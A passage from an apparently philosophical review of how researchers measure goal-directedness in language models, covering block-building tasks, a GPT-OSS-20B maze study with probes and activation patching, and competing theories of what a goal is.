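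Long conversations can make models worse at everything, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, which suggests that length wasn't the main problem. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The researchers report that even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its skills allowed, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly perfect scores elsewhere.

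The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers recorded how readily each model rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general trait.

However, a model that makes little effort on every task can still get a high score. If it takes one reading per block even when measuring is its only job, its measured ability will be low, so it will seem to be doing its best. The researchers have to assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into subtasks, as *GDM paper* points out.

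The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. The researchers mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one reading may be pursuing brevity effectively, and its low score would then mean that it has a different goal, not that it has none.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an examination of the model's internal activity. At each turn, the model saw a whole maze as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one step. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense walls with no loops. On average, 97.3% of the model's steps were optimal in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest.

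The researchers then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting and rotating them, swapping their rows and columns, and exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't succeeding through a habit such as preferring to go right.

In another version, a locked door blocked the route and the model needed a key to open it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. This comparison works like the disconnection check in the adaptation test, and it suggests that the model had fetched the key mostly as a means to the goal.

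The key still affected the model's moves when it was useless. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's suboptimal steps took it towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of attempts. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71% against 76%). The researchers suspect the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

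To examine the model's internal states, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict information from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. One probe predicted what each square of the maze contained and was right about 70% of the time. On mazes where it was 76% accurate, a simpler, linear probe was only 39% accurate. The better probe's predictions of where the goal and the model were had an average error of less than two squares, even in the largest mazes, but it located walls poorly.

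Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here because routes contain straight stretches, so a probe that detected only the first move and repeated it would also easily beat it.

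The researchers then checked whether the model's steps made sense on the map they had decoded from its activations. The last column below covers only steps that were mistakes in the real maze.

| Width of maze | Steps optimal in the real maze | Steps optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
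| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

They interpret the last column as evidence that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise internal representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they are right, behaviour alone understates how consistently the model pursues its goal.

But the other columns suggest the opposite. If the decoded map showed what the model believed, the model's steps should fit that map better than they fit the real maze, yet they fit it worse at every maze size. In the largest mazes, 61.1% of the steps that were mistakes on the decoded map were optimal in the real maze, almost the same as the 60.1% in the table. In the smallest mazes, 86.6% were. The simplest explanation is that the model was using information that the probe missed.

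The researchers blame this result on their method, which chose only the single most probable square for the model's position and for the goal's. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more steps than the real maze did. But each extra candidate gives a step another chance to count as optimal, so some improvement was to be expected regardless of what the model represented.

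Behaviour and probes also diverged over time. The map was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, just before it acted. Perhaps the model no longer needed the map once it had chosen a move, or kept the information in a form the probe couldn't read.

### Reading a state and changing it

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about the goal. An investigator has to change the internal state to find out whether the model uses that information, as with the simulated creatures that caught falling blocks.

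The maze researchers tried this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the goal or of the model and had no optimal first move in common. For example, they tested whether the model would go left in a maze where it should go right if they copied in activations from a maze where it should go left. When they copied a single layer, the model did not make the other maze's move in any of the 456 runs. When they copied every layer at once, its choice always changed. In 144 control runs where the move should have stayed the same, it did.

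Copying activations at a single layer failed, but this doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of where the goal is, because the information may be spread over many layers. The success with all layers doesn't reveal much about the representation either, because copying every layer's activations for the maze's text is very close to showing the model the other maze.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up this work by testing the same model in a maze with a key and a door. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When they transplanted a stretch of reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them much less control, even though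 probes could read those activations well.

The written reasoning therefore does affect what the model does, and it is easier to manipulate than the activations. But a model that goes left after being given a transplanted argument for going left may only be acting on the argument's conclusion. To show that the text encodes a goal, an investigator could transplant only a statement of what to reach, such as the key, and check whether the model reaches it from several starting points.

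Okcu and colleagues also estimated how far each move fell short of the best one, given the beliefs they decoded and the values they inferred from the model's choices. The average shortfall dropped from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. The earlier figure is hard to interpret, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning, barely better than chance, compared with 45% afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

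Changing activations can work well for other concepts. *Don't Ask* (2026) pushed models' activations along directions that its probes had found and used another model to judge the resulting text. For all 32 combinations of model and concept, the text moved in the intended direction more often than chance, with a median of 82%. So the disappointing results in the mazes don't reflect a general inability to steer models.

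But an edit can steer a model's answer without changing its goal. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that researchers also need to check whether later computation uses the edited state as it would use a natural one. An edit might make a model choose "left" just by making that word more likely. If the edit moved the goal in the model's representation of the maze, the model's later moves and its estimate of the remaining distance should change too.

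Even a successful edit of this kind would change only the model's belief about where the goal is, and the model would still be trying to reach the goal square. A direct test of a represented goal would use two prompts with the same maze, one asking the model to reach the goal square and the other asking it to reach the key. An investigator would copy as little as possible from one run to the other, then check whether the model headed for the new target and went around any obstacles on the way. The 2026 abstract *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions for a similar purpose, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them.

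Decoding helps an interpretationist decide which beliefs to attribute to a model. A representationalist can use it to find a candidate for the goal state, but she needs the intervention to show that this state guides behaviour. The intervention also suits the causal theory of action. The causal account of goal pursuit needs neither procedure.

### The objection that no method is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a model's internals can't make up for the weaknesses of behavioural measures. One reason is that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, even within a single system, so a probe that recognises one may miss another. Another is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse may look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star may not know she is heading for Venus.

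Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The weights of a linear network multiply out to a simple rule for dividing the data, and networks trained on different tasks should usually end up with different rules. If so, the weights contained the information in a form the probes couldn't extract, a possibility that Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. An investigator could also have identified each network's task by giving it examples from both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly. The experiment also compared weights across many networks,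 whereas the maze probes read the activations of one network as it ran.

The point about the outside world is stronger. If the mouse represents only something yellow, no probe will find a representation of cheese. But an experimenter can offer it yellow plastic and white cheese. If it takes the plastic, "yellow things" describes what it was looking for better than "cheese" does. Someone who thinks its evolutionary history made cheese the goal would disagree, but that disagreement is about what a goal is, and a measurement can't settle it.

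Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that a score depends on which variables an investigator includes and how specifically she describes the goal. The best reply is that a score can be objective once investigators fix the candidate goal, the variables and the test situations. Anyone who gives GPT-4o the same block tasks and uses the same formula should get the same score, apart from random variation. The fit between a formal model and a system is also a fact about the system, because identical choices can't explain why two language models get different scores.

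An experimenter can also find out how specifically to describe a mouse's goal by changing the cheese or the day. Removing the door from the maze answered a question of this kind about the key. But no investigator can ask every such question, so some descriptions will still fit the evidence equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept all this, since they allow that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. But the reply can't establish that a high score amounts to having a goal. That requires an account of what a goal is, and two investigators can disagree about the account even if they agree on every score.

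They recommend simulating groups of agents and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This could reveal behaviour that a single-agent test would miss. But somebody still has to decide what counts as persistence and which agents to include, so simulation doesn't avoid the problem they raise.

### What each account would conclude

A causal theorist can be fairly confident that the model pursues the goal in the maze, because its moves affect whether it reaches the goal and it usually chooses moves that get it there. It also mostly ignored the key when the key no longer opened anything. She would want to know whether the model would adapt if "left" started to move it right, since the reflections and rotations changed the layout but not what each move did. The patching results wouldn't change her verdict, because a model can reach the goal even if the mechanism it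 uses is widely distributed.

An interpretationist would reach a similar conclusion by asking what best predicts the model's steps. On average across the five maze sizes, the real layout predicts 86.9% of the steps and the decoded map predicts 82.5%. The interpretationist should therefore attribute to the model a roughly accurate view of the maze, a desire to reach the goal and a weak attraction to keys. If a better probe produced a map that predicted more steps than the real layout, he should instead attribute to the model the beliefs represented by that map. In the block tasks, he might better predict when a model stops early by also attributing to it a desire to finish quickly.

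The probes found information about where the goal is, but nobody showed that changing a specific internal state makes the model pursue something else in the maze. Whether it does is the most important question for a representationalist, so the same data give her less reason for confidence than they give the causal theorist.

A selection theorist would object that the experiments recorded what the models do now, not what training rewarded. If training favoured going towards keys because that led to success in games, then fetching keys may be one of the things the model's behaviour is for, even in a maze where the key is useless. The theorist would also ask whether training had rewarded short answers before calling the models that rushed the block-building task unmotivated. To check, the theorist could compare versions of a model saved at different stages of training and see whether the tendency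 to go towards keys appeared only after training in which collecting them had helped it succeed.
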